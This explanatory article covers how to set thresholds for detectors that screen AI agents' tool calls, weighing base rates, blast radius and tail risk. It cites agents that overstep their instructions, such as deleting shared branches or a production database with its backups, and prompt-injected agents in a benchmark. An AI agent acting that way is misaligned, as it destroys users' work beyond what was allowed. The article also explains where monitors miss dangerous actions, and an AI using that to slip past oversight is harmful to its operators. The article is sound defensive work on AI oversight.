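# Setting detector thresholds for AI agents by the damage a miss could do

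## What do a detector's threshold, a base rate and a blast radius mean?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages, so a mistake in its output can change something outside the conversation. Many operators therefore place a detector between the agent and its tools, which gives each proposed action a danger score before it runs. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every action whose score reaches it. The system may refuse a flagged action or hold it until a person has reviewed it. An approval checker is a detector that is itself a language model and decides whether another model's proposed action may run.

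A detector with a lower threshold flags more actions, so it stops more of the dangerous ones but also interrupts harmless work more often. The choice of threshold depends on how rare dangerous actions are and how much damage a single one could do.

### From a score to an outcome

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the approval checker in the company's coding agent, includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Programmers usually keep some branches on their own machine and others on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

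Suppose a detector gives that command a score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the command runs and deletes the branches from the server for everyone. With the threshold at 0.2, the same score makes the system hold the command and ask the user first. Whether the flag was correct depends on what the user wanted, which the detector can only infer. If the team had retired all of those branches and the user did mean the shared ones, the same command was harmless.

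There are four possible outcomes:

| | The action is dangerous | The action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the threshold | Catch | False alarm |
| Score below the threshold | Miss | Correct pass |

Three ratios summarize a detector's results. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the detector lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. (Anthropic uses the equivalent terms "false-negative rate" and "false-positive rate".) Precision is the share of flagged actions that are dangerous. If dangerous actions of the same kind become rarer, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same, because each is measured within only one group of actions. Precision falls sharply, because it depends on how many flagged actions come from each group.

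Some detectors have no visible number to adjust. The first stage of the checker in Claude Code outputs a single yes or no, and Anthropic made it cautious by instructing it to "err on the side of blocking". The wording of that instruction serves as the threshold.

### A different threshold or a better detector

Each threshold gives a detector one operating point, which is a pair of miss rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The curve runs from the point where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero, to the point where the threshold is so low that it flags everything and both rates are one. A detector that flags at random lies on the straight line between those two points.

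Suppose a detector misses 10% of dangerous actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the operator lowers the threshold, it might miss 2% and flag 5%. This moves the same detector to another point on its curve. A better detector would have a higher curve, and might miss 2% while still flagging only 1%. People who ask for a "stricter" monitor could mean either change. Lowering the threshold takes a minute but causes more false alarms. Improving the detector takes a better model, more information about the action or more computing time, and lets the operator reduce misses, false alarms or both.

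In Anthropic's tests of a two-stage detector, the cautious first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary traffic and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The second stage reconsidered the flagged actions with step-by-step reasoning. Adding it cut the share of ordinary traffic flagged to 0.4% but raised the share of overstepping actions missed to 17%.

Random selection provides a baseline for judging whether the second stage adds anything. Axelsson points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that an operator can achieve any performance on the straight line between two operating points by choosing between them at random, so a detector that falls below that line is not worth building. Discarding the first stage's flags at random until only 0.4% of ordinary traffic remained flagged would have left a detection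 rate of about 4%, whereas the full system reached 83%. The second stage therefore does discriminate, although the published figures are not enough to tell whether a higher threshold on the first stage alone would have done as well. There were only 52 dangerous actions, so the 17% miss rate amounts to about nine commands.

### What a score of 0.2 means

An ROC curve depends only on how a detector ranks actions. Squaring every score would turn a 0.2 into a 0.04 but leave the ranking, and therefore the curve, unchanged. So a detector can have an excellent curve even if its scores can't be read as probabilities. Scores are calibrated probabilities when they match frequencies, so that a fifth of all actions scored 0.2 turn out to be dangerous. An operator doesn't need calibration to rank actions, but does need it to weigh the chance of harm against its size.

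A detector can easily lose its calibration when the base rate changes. The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous, before the detector looks at any of them. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, so developers collect or invent them to test a detector, and the test set ends up with a far larger share of them than real traffic. Suppose half the actions in a test set are dangerous, and the detector is calibrated there, so 99% of the actions it scores 0.99 are dangerous. The operator then deploys it where one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Even if dangerous and safe actions each look just as they did in testing, an action scored 0.99 now has a slightly under 1% chance of being dangerous.

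### The base-rate problem

If 100 of a million actions are dangerous, the invented detector, with its 10% miss rate and 1% false-alarm rate, catches 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or 9,999. Fewer than 1% of its 10,089 alarms are correct. The next table compares that result with three alternatives.

| Operating point | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
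|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% misses, 1% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Same detector, lower threshold: 2% misses, 5% false alarms | 98 | 2 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Better detector: no misses, 1% false alarms | 100 | 0 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Better detector: 10% misses, 0.01% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |

In the third row, a detector that never misses anything still has a precision of only 1%, because nearly all of its alarms come from the enormous harmless group. Precision gets close to 50% only when the false-alarm rate is cut, here by a factor of a hundred.

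Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins in a computer system's records. He imagined a small site that generates a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 is suspicious. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, the site's single security officer would face about a hundred false alarms a day and at most two true ones. He concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions. In the published results he reviewed, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his imagined site, though a few came close to the requirement.

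The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are less certain. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions and called such probabilities subjective. He also had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested to him that people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

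His calculation also treats every intrusion alike, whether it exposes a lunch menu or destroys the payroll. The million-action example has the same gap. An action that the detector passes has only about one chance in 99,000 of being dangerous, but ten dangerous actions still run. Lowering the threshold to the second row of the table would stop eight of them and add 39,996 false alarms, or roughly 5,000 for each additional catch. The base rate helps determine that ratio, but not how much damage each catch prevents. Five thousand false alarms are far too many to save someone an afternoon's work, but they may be worth accepting if a miss could wipe out a company's records.

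### Blast radius

The missing quantity is called the blast radius, a term from explosives for the distance within which a bomb does damage. Cloud engineers adopted it for failures in large computer systems. Amazon Web Services used the idea before the phrase was common. *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (All Things Distributed, 2018) recounts that the company introduced Availability Zones in March 2008. These are groups of data-center capacity that share no low-level dependencies, such as power supply, with one another, so a failure in one should not spread to the others.

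In April 2011 a botched network change made 13% of the storage volumes in one Amazon cloud zone unavailable. The affected machines kept retrying and overloaded a shared control system, which disrupted service across the whole region. Brooker, Chen and Ping (2020), in *Millions of Tiny Databases*, cite that outage as the inspiration for a database that they split into many small independent cells, each serving few clients. Amazon's engineers try to make outages rare and short, and also to limit how many customers and resources each one affects, which the paper calls "blast radius reduction". The Paper Trail's *Availability in AWS' Physalia* (2020), a commentary on the same database, describes recovery time as the length of an outage and blast radius as its width. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a manifesto for testing live systems by deliberately causing faults in them, includes "Minimize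 Blast Radius" among its principles.

How far a failure reaches is separate from how often it happens, and engineers kept that distinction when they began applying the term "blast radius" to agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines blast radius as everything that a single error or break-in could touch or change before someone or something has to grant fresh permission. It therefore depends on the agent's credentials and permissions, and a warning in the agent's prompt does not reduce it. Jarmak cites a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The agent also deleted the backups, because the same credentials gave access to both. The report is one person's account and doesn't establish how often this happens, but the fault is easy to check for in any system.

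Other papers apply "blast radius" to a single action. *AgentTrust* (2026) proposes a checker that can allow, warn about, block or escalate each tool call, and notes that one call can delete a filesystem or send secrets to an attacker. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces instructions that tell a coding agent to weigh the "reversibility and blast radius" of its actions. They let the agent edit local files and run tests freely, but require it to ask before deleting a branch.

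Setting a different threshold for each action requires this second, narrower sense of blast radius, though the first sense limits how large it can be. If the agent's credentials don't permit deletions on the shared server, the branch command can do no harm there, whatever its score. If they do, the damage depends on whether the branch was an abandoned experiment or the only copy of a month's work, and on whether a colleague can restore it. In what follows, blast radius means how much damage an action could do if it went wrong, counting both how far the damage reaches and how hard it is to reverse. Agents can misjudge this. Anthropic lists honestly mistaking a shared resource for a test one as a cause of dangerous actions.

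### Two policies

One simple policy for handling the base-rate problem is to set the threshold so that alarms are few and mostly right, for instance by requiring a minimum precision or by capping the number of flags at what reviewers can read. Where dangerous actions are rare, this raises the threshold. The policy protects reviewers' attention but does not account for the damage that missed actions might do.

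The other policy is a consequence-weighted threshold, which the operator sets lower for actions where a miss would do more damage. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that the strength of failure detection should depend on the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do. Deleting records or moving money calls for more reliable controls than working in a test environment. The framework does not give numerical thresholds. Affordances also partly concern the likelihood of failure, since Partnership on AI expects an agent with lasting memory and a free choice of tools to fail more often in subtle or cascading ways.

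Suppose two actions each have a calibrated score of 0.05. One rewrites a file in a disposable test environment, and the other deletes branches from the team's server. An operator who wants at least half of the flags at any given score to be correct sets the threshold at 0.5 and lets both actions run. An operator who considers the possible damage lets the first run and stops the second, knowing that nineteen out of twenty such stops will be false alarms. The second operator still takes frequency into account, because a calibrated score already reflects the base rate.

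## What does decision theory say the threshold should depend on?

Whether stopping one dangerous deletion justifies nineteen false alarms depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much damage a catch prevents. Decision theory uses these two quantities to set the threshold.

### The rule for a calibrated score

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a cost matrix, a table with one cost for each combination of decision and truth. For an agent's action it looks like this:

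| | The action is dangerous | The action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flag it | a: handling a real catch | b: interrupting harmless work |
| Let it run | c: the damage | d: usually nothing |

Let p be the calibrated probability that the action is dangerous. Flagging it costs p × a + (1 − p) × b on average, and letting it run costs p × c + (1 − p) × d. Flagging is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × (b − d) ≤ p × (c − a)

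The difference b − d is the cost of a false alarm, C_FA: what the operator loses by stopping a harmless action instead of letting it run. The difference c − a is the damage that a flag would prevent, C_M. Solving for p gives the rule:

**flag when p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)**

Elkan requires both differences to be positive. If stopping harmless work had no downside, the best policy would be to flag everything, and the operator wouldn't need a detector.

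Suppose a false alarm costs $2, roughly a minute or two of a programmer's time. If a miss costs $20, the threshold is 2/22, or about 0.09. It falls to about 0.001 if a miss costs $2,000, and to about 0.000001 if a miss costs $2 million. The branch deletion, which scored 0.05, is worth flagging if that would prevent at least $38 of damage, nineteen times the cost of a false alarm.

The formula can also be used backwards, to work out what a threshold implies about the relative harm of misses and false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 on a calibrated score makes sense only if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm. An operator who uses 0.5 for every action is therefore acting as if this were true even for a production database, though few operators would say it is. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, call this "reverse engineering".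 They add that it recovers the values that would justify a threshold, which may not be the values that led anyone to choose it.

Several fields arrived at this rule separately. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces it through cost/loss models, medical decision-making and machine learning. Physicians call this fraction the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating a patient does more good than harm. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting C_M for B and C_FA for H gives the same formula. They report that clinicians have not used it widely because its thresholds looked implausibly far from those doctors apply in practice.

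The rule minimizes expected loss, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 million counts the same as a certain loss of $2. An operator more averse to extreme losses would set the threshold even lower.

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, point out that with a poorly calibrated detector the operator has to find a good threshold by trial and error, and repeat the search whenever the mix of cases changes. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes such a search, in which the operator tries each candidate threshold on a set of labeled cases, adds up the losses from the errors, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total.

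### What belongs in the two costs

Because C_M is a difference, it can be small even when the damage is enormous. Kaivanto and Steel give the example of a disease with no effective treatment, where a missed diagnosis does little harm because a correct one would have changed little. Similarly, stopping an agent from posting a password that is already public prevents almost no harm. C_M is also low for a deletion that a backup can reverse in a minute, however many files are deleted.

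Elkan warns that people often fill in cost matrices inconsistently. The matrix published with a well-known dataset on German bank loans assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. But refusing a loan produces the same cash flow whoever the customer is, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. With one customer for each combination of decision and outcome, the bank ends up 4 units poorer, while with four customers who borrow and repay, it ends up 4 units richer. The difference between these two cases is therefore 8, but it comes out as 6 under the published matrix.

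This error does not change the threshold. The published matrix gives 1/(1 + 5), or one-sixth. Elkan's consistent accounting, with 0 for every refusal, a loss of 5 for a default and a gain of 1 for a repaid loan, also gives one-sixth, because only the differences within each column matter. Counting the same item twice does make the threshold wrong. A bank that charged the lost profit to refusals and also credited it to approvals would get 2/7 and lend to customers it should refuse.

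Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a subtler kind of double counting, in which the same event helps define both the probability and the cost. Their example is recurrent blood clots, where the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent. A detector for agents can have the same fault. Suppose its score is the probability that the user did not authorize a deletion, and that one unauthorized deletion in ten destroys something worth $20,000 while the rest do no harm. C_M should then be the average loss, $2,000, and entering $20,000 would make the threshold about ten times too low. If the score were instead the probability that the deletion destroys something valuable, $20,000 would be correct.

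### Where the base rate enters

The rule so far contains no base rate, because p already includes it. Bayes' rule shows how, and it is simplest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence:

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × LR

Here π is the base rate, and LR is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the detector's evidence would be if the action were dangerous than if it were harmless. The threshold rule in odds is p / (1 − p) ≥ C_FA / C_M. Substituting one into the other gives

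**flag when LR ≥ [(1 − π) / π] × [C_FA / C_M]**

This is the same rule with the evidence separated from the prior expectation. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for detecting electronic signals.

The table below applies both versions to the $2 false alarm. Its third column, π × C_M, is the average damage per action if the operator checked nothing.

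| Damage from a miss | Base rate | Average damage per unchecked action | Probability threshold | Likelihood ratio needed to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.002 | 0.09 | 1,000 |
| $2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.20 | 0.001 | 10 |
| $2 million | 1 in 10,000 | $200 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| $2 million | 1 in 10 million | $0.20 | 0.000001 | 10 |

For the $20 actions, the evidence must favor danger by about 1,000 to 1 to justify a flag. For the $2 million actions at the same base rate, the system should stop each one unless the evidence favors harmlessness by more than 100 to 1. But if those actions are dangerous only once in 10 million times, the evidence must favor danger by 10 to 1, the same ratio as for the $2,000 actions. The probability threshold is still one in a million, but the lower base rate means it takes more evidence to reach it.

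When dangerous actions are rare, the required likelihood ratio is very close to C_FA / (π × C_M), so it depends on damage and frequency through their product. If one class of actions is ten times as damaging as another but a tenth as likely to be dangerous, both need about the same evidence to be flagged. Once π × C_M exceeds the cost of a false alarm, flagging becomes the default.

Kaivanto and Steel work through a medical case in which only the base rate changes. They use a published estimate that missing a case of tuberculosis is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and calculate the best threshold for a fairly weak test in three populations. In the United States, where prevalence is 5 in 10,000, the best threshold flags 1.6% of healthy people and 14% of sick people. In Romania, where prevalence is about 12 in 10,000, it flags 10% of healthy people and 40% of sick people. In the Zambian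 province of Lusaka, where prevalence is 87 in 10,000, it flags 78% and 96%.

They conclude that base rates affect the threshold much more than costs do. That is fair for tuberculosis, where prevalence differs widely between populations, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. Their formula for the best cut-off gives equal weight to the logarithms of the cost ratio and the base-rate ratio, so whichever varies more in practice matters more. The damage an agent can do ranges from deleting a scratch file to destroying a company, so for agents the costs may well vary more than the base rates.

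The relevant base rate π is the share of dangerous actions within the class that the threshold governs. Agents may rarely propose to delete a production database, but if one in twenty of those proposals is a mistake, the base rate for that class is 5%. How often agents propose it affects the total damage over a year, but not whether to stop a particular proposal.

An operator can account for the base rate by correcting the scores or by moving the threshold, but doing both would count it twice. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the scores when only the proportions of dangerous and harmless actions have changed. Silva Filho and colleagues instead lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 for a classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases but used where positives are four times as common as negatives.

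For a detector calibrated on a balanced test set, score / (1 − score) equals the likelihood ratio. The required ratios of 1,000, 10 and 0.01 then correspond to raw scores of 0.999, 0.91 and 0.01. On that scale, 0.91 is the right threshold for an action that could destroy $2,000 of work, though it may look lax.

### A separate threshold for each action

The derivation does not require all actions to share one pair of costs, so a consequence-weighted threshold can vary with the costs of each action. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that when costs differ from case to case, each record gets its own threshold.

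Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent more fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in customer annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses x, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. A false alarm therefore costs the bank 20 + 0.02x dollars, and stopping fraud gains it 20 + x. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud reaches 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it reaches 2.1%.

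As payments get larger still, the threshold levels off just under 2% instead of approaching zero, because the profit lost by refusing a legitimate customer grows along with the possible fraud. The three-damage example didn't show this effect because it fixed the cost of a false alarm at $2. Delaying some consequential agent actions can also do serious harm. Delaying an urgent security patch to a million machines may do far more harm than delaying a test run, so the threshold for the patch should fall by less than the damage a miss could do would suggest on its own.

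In practice, somebody has to estimate both the cost and the probability for each new action. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, announced a paper with Bianca Zadrozny on this problem. The paper starts from the observation that both are unknown for new cases and that a system must learn to estimate them. For an agent, the cost estimate might come from a lookup table of commands or from a model that reads the action and its surroundings. Experiments can test whether language models apply such a rule well when given the costs.

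### More than two responses

A real system can allow an action, refuse it, run a slower automated check, or ask a person. Chow worked out the basic theory in 1970 for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives his rule for two classes. If either kind of error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of a given class lies between c and 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

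With unequal costs the two cut-offs are no longer symmetrical, but the method is the same: write down the expected cost of each response and choose the cheapest. Suppose that asking a person costs $2 and always gives the right answer, and that refusing a harmless action costs $50 in lost work. A second automated check costs 5 cents, catches 90% of dangerous actions, wrongly suspects 5% of harmless ones, and passes its suspicions to the person. If those error rates hold whatever the initial score was, the cheapest responses are as follows:

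| Damage from a miss | Allow if the chance of danger is below | Run the second check up to | Ask a person up to | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 109 | 1 in 2 | 96% | 96% |
| $2,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 109 | 96% | 96% |
| $2 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 108,000 | 96% | 96% |

If the reviewer never errs, more damage lowers the two cut-offs for closer scrutiny but not the one for refusal, because the only reason to refuse without asking is to save the $2 a review costs. But people do err. If the reviewer approves one dangerous action in ten, the cut-off for refusal falls from 96% to 19% for an action that could do $2,000 of damage, and to about 1 in 4,200 for one that could do $2 million. Doubt about the reviewer is therefore the best reason to refuse a potentially very damaging action outright when the probability that it is dangerous is low.

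The table has the same structure as a rule that physicians use to decide whether to order a test. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two cut-offs for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor treats without testing. In between, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both cut-offs follow from the ordinary treatment threshold and the accuracy of the test, and a more accurate test is useful over a wider range of probabilities.

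*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. This objection is fairly weak, because the rule only needs to place each action on the correct side of a cut-off. If a miss would cost $2,000, an action that should score 0.3 but scores 0.6 still goes to a person. Errors matter near the cut-offs, which lie at probabilities that are very hard to estimate when a miss would cost $2 million.

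The same paper describes an alternative by Pietraszek that minimizes loss while keeping the share of cases the classifier declines to decide under a fixed limit. This suits a team whose reviewers can read only so many requests a day. The limit works like raising the price of each review, and the system should use the available reviews where they prevent the most expected damage.

### When blocking everything is the best rule

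A detector can be informative and still not be worth using. Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, tests for this by comparing a detector with the two policies that need no detector at all, flagging nothing and flagging everything. Its measure is net benefit:

net benefit = (catches / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of actions, and t is the probability threshold derived from the operator's costs. Since t / (1 − t) equals C_FA / C_M, the second term expresses false alarms as the number of catches they cancel out. If a false alarm costs $2 and a miss costs $2,000, a thousand false alarms cancel out one catch.

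Among a million actions, the invented detector's higher threshold caught 90 of the 100 dangerous ones with 9,999 false alarms, and its lower threshold caught 98 with 49,995. Their net benefits, in catches per million actions, are:

| Policy | $20 miss | $2,000 miss | $2 million miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher threshold | −910 | 80 | 89.99 |
| Lower threshold | −4,902 | 48 | 97.95 |
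| Flag everything | −99,890 | −900 | 99.00 |

For $20 actions, both settings are worse than having no detector. For $2,000 actions, the higher threshold is best. For $2 million actions, flagging everything is better than either setting, even though it raises almost a million false alarms.

An operator can choose among these policies without knowing the damage precisely. Flagging nothing is cheapest if a miss costs less than about $220. The higher threshold is cheapest from there to about $10,000, the lower threshold is cheapest between about $10,000 and $950,000, and flagging everything is cheapest above that. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three will often lead to the same choice.

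The last result follows from the risk in the actions that the detector passes. At the higher threshold, about one passed action in 99,000 is dangerous. At $2 million per dangerous action, the average loss from letting a passed action run is about $20, ten times the cost of interrupting it. The detector's "safe" verdict is therefore not reliable enough to act on, even though it is almost always correct.

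The general condition follows from the likelihood-ratio rule. Blocking everything is best when even the most reassuring result that the detector can give leaves the likelihood ratio at or above the required level. For a detector with a fixed threshold, a pass has a likelihood ratio equal to the miss rate divided by one minus the false-alarm rate, so the condition is

**miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate) ≥ [(1 − π) / π] × [C_FA / C_M]**

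In the $2 million case, the right side is 0.01. The left side is 0.10 at the higher threshold and 0.02 at the lower one, so neither setting justifies letting an action run. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the miss rate would have to fall just below 1% to justify running the actions the detector passes.

Doctors face the same situation. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* considers HIV-infected patients in Uganda whose sputum smears show no tuberculosis but whose doctors still suspect it. If the suspicion is strong enough, a negative result on the more sensitive Xpert test would still leave the probability of disease above the treatment threshold, so the doctor should start treatment without ordering the test.

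The weaker the detector, the more easily a class of actions meets the condition. If a detector provides no information, its likelihood ratio is one for every action, so the best choice is to block everything if π × C_M is greater than (1 − π) × C_FA and allow everything if it is smaller. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate how the best threshold approaches this limit using tests for childhood lead poisoning. In the published figures they used, a false alarm cost $105 more than a correct negative result, a miss cost $1,798 more than a correct diagnosis, and 12% of those tested had the condition. The likelihood ratio required to flag a child was therefore 0.43. With a test barely better than chance, the best threshold flags nearly every healthy child, and the false-alarm rate falls toward 5% only as the test becomes almost perfect.

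For an agent, "block everything" means a fixed rule for one class of actions, such as requiring a person's approval for every deletion on a production server. The operator can enforce the rule by withholding the permission. The calculation assumes that the thousandth interruption is no more burdensome than the first and that the person reads it with the same care. If either assumption fails, C_FA rises or C_M falls, and a blanket rule becomes worthwhile only at a higher level of damage.

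## Should the average loss or the worst loss set the threshold?

The threshold rule derived above minimizes expected loss. An operator who could absorb a hundred small losses but not a single enormous one may want a different criterion. Statisticians, economists and financial engineers have developed several, which can lead to different thresholds for the same detector.

### A detector with two settings

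Suppose a miss costs $500,000, a false alarm costs $10, and the operator must choose between two settings. In every million actions, the strict setting misses one dangerous action and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless ones. The loose setting misses two and wrongly flags 0.4%. Anthropic reported these flag rates for its one-stage and two-stage detectors, and the other numbers are invented.

The strict setting costs $0.50 per action in misses and $0.85 in false alarms, or $1.35 in total. The loose setting costs $1.00 in misses and $0.04 in false alarms, or $1.04 in total, so it has the lower expected loss. The strict setting prevents one more miss per million actions but adds 81,000 false alarms, which cost $810,000. It would be worth the extra money only if a miss cost more than $810,000.

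The best argument for expected loss is that an operator who runs many similar, independent actions will lose close to the average per action. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same criterion to the decision to release an AI model. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay should allow the release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds start even and the harm rate is one in 10,000, reaching those odds takes at least 92,097 trials without a failure.

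### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) presents a method for minimizing it in investment portfolios. The method starts from a simpler measure, value at risk, which is the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with a given probability β. CVaR is the mean of the losses above that amount. Common choices for β are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which correspond to the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of outcomes.

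Their definition assumes that losses vary smoothly, but losses in the detector example are always $0, $10 or $500,000. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a version that works for any losses L:

**CVaR = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − β) }**

E stands for the average, taken here over the top of a list of actions sorted from most to least costly. The worst 1% of a million actions is 10,000. At the strict setting, these are one miss and 9,999 false alarms, with an average cost of about $60. At the loose setting, they are two misses, about 4,000 false alarms and about 6,000 actions that cost nothing. Their average cost is $104, so the strict setting now looks better.

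| Measure | Strict | Loose | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per action | $1.35 | $1.04 | Loose |
| CVaR, worst 10% | $13.50 | $10.40 | Loose |
| CVaR, worst 5% | $20.00 | $20.80 | Strict |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $60 | $104 | Strict |
| Value at risk, β = 0.99 | $10 | $0 | Loose |
| Largest possible loss | $500,000 | $500,000 | Tie |

The three customary levels of CVaR give different results, so an operator who adopts the measure still has to defend a choice of level. Value at risk is worse because at β = 0.99 it doesn't reflect the misses at either setting. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) likewise criticize measures based on a single cut-off, because such measures contain no information about the more extreme losses beyond it. They favor CVaR for language models because most outputs are harmless, so an average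 over all of them can hide rare but serious harm.

CVaR, by contrast, gives too little weight to frequent, moderate harm. The strict setting raises about 85,000 false alarms per million actions, but CVaR covers only the worst 1% and so counts just 9,999 of them. If the setting flagged half of all harmless actions, its CVaR would still be $60, but its expected loss would rise to about $5.50 per action.

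One remedy is to use both measures. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* describes how investors can maximize their expected return while keeping CVaR under a limit. An operator could likewise choose the setting with the lowest expected loss among those that meet a CVaR limit. Only the strict setting meets a limit of $80 for the worst 1%. Both settings meet a limit of $110, so the operator would choose the loose one, which has the lower expected loss. The operator needs the expected-loss criterion as well as the limit because, as Chen and colleagues note, a system can meet any risk limit by refusing every request.

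*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for agents based on a tail measure. Before each step, the safeguard samples 200 possible outputs, gives each a risk score, and averages roughly the highest 5%, with slightly more weight on the worst. It rejects the step if this average exceeds what is left of the risk budget for the whole task. In tests on an agent running GPT-4o, with malicious instructions inserted in its prompt, attacks succeeded 40% of the time. With an ordinary average instead of the tail measure, 72% succeeded.

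That comparison is fair only if the budget for the average was also lowered, because the mean of all the costs can't exceed the mean of the highest ones. With no budget, 73% of attacks succeeded, so the average provided almost no protection. But an overly generous budget would not explain why the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks with the average, 72% against nearly 80%.

On a separate benchmark, Pan and colleagues report that the safeguard missed 4% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 37% of benign ones. The 37% matches the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete. They also report 43% on the same measure for an agent with no safeguard, which can't have raised any false alarms, so we can't infer much from these figures about how often the safeguard interrupts harmless work.

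### Losses added up over a year

The CVaR figures above measure the risk of each action separately, but an operator may care more about the total loss over a year. The next table shows the average total loss in the worst 1% of years, assuming that misses occur independently.

| Actions per year | Average year, strict | Average year, loose | Worst 1% of years, strict | Worst 1% of years, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
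| 1 million | $1.35 million | $1.04 million | $3.07 million | $3.34 million |
| 10 million | $13.5 million | $10.4 million | $18.2 million | $16.8 million |

At a million actions a year, the strict setting still has a slightly lower CVaR. Every false alarm now adds to the CVaR, because even the worst years include a full year of interruptions. The loose setting becomes better somewhere between three and four million actions a year. As an operator runs more actions, each year's loss comes closer to the average, and the choice between the two criteria matters less.

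Losses average out only if the misses are independent. If an attacker finds one command that the detector always passes and uses it on every customer, it causes hundreds of misses in the same week, and spreading the risk over many actions no longer protects the operator.

A design can limit both kinds of loss. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a theoretical design for a safe AI system whose guardrail withholds any single prediction expected to raise the odds of a harmful event by a set amount or more. The design also sets a separate limit on the increase over the whole deployment.

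### The worst possible outcome

Minimax selects the rule whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, so it is attractive when nobody can estimate them or when an attacker is searching for what the detector misses. Economists call it maximin when they state it in terms of gains.

Both settings in the example can miss, so both have a worst outcome of $500,000 and minimax ranks them equally. If the operator flags everything, the worst outcome is a $10 false alarm, so an operator who follows minimax would block every action.

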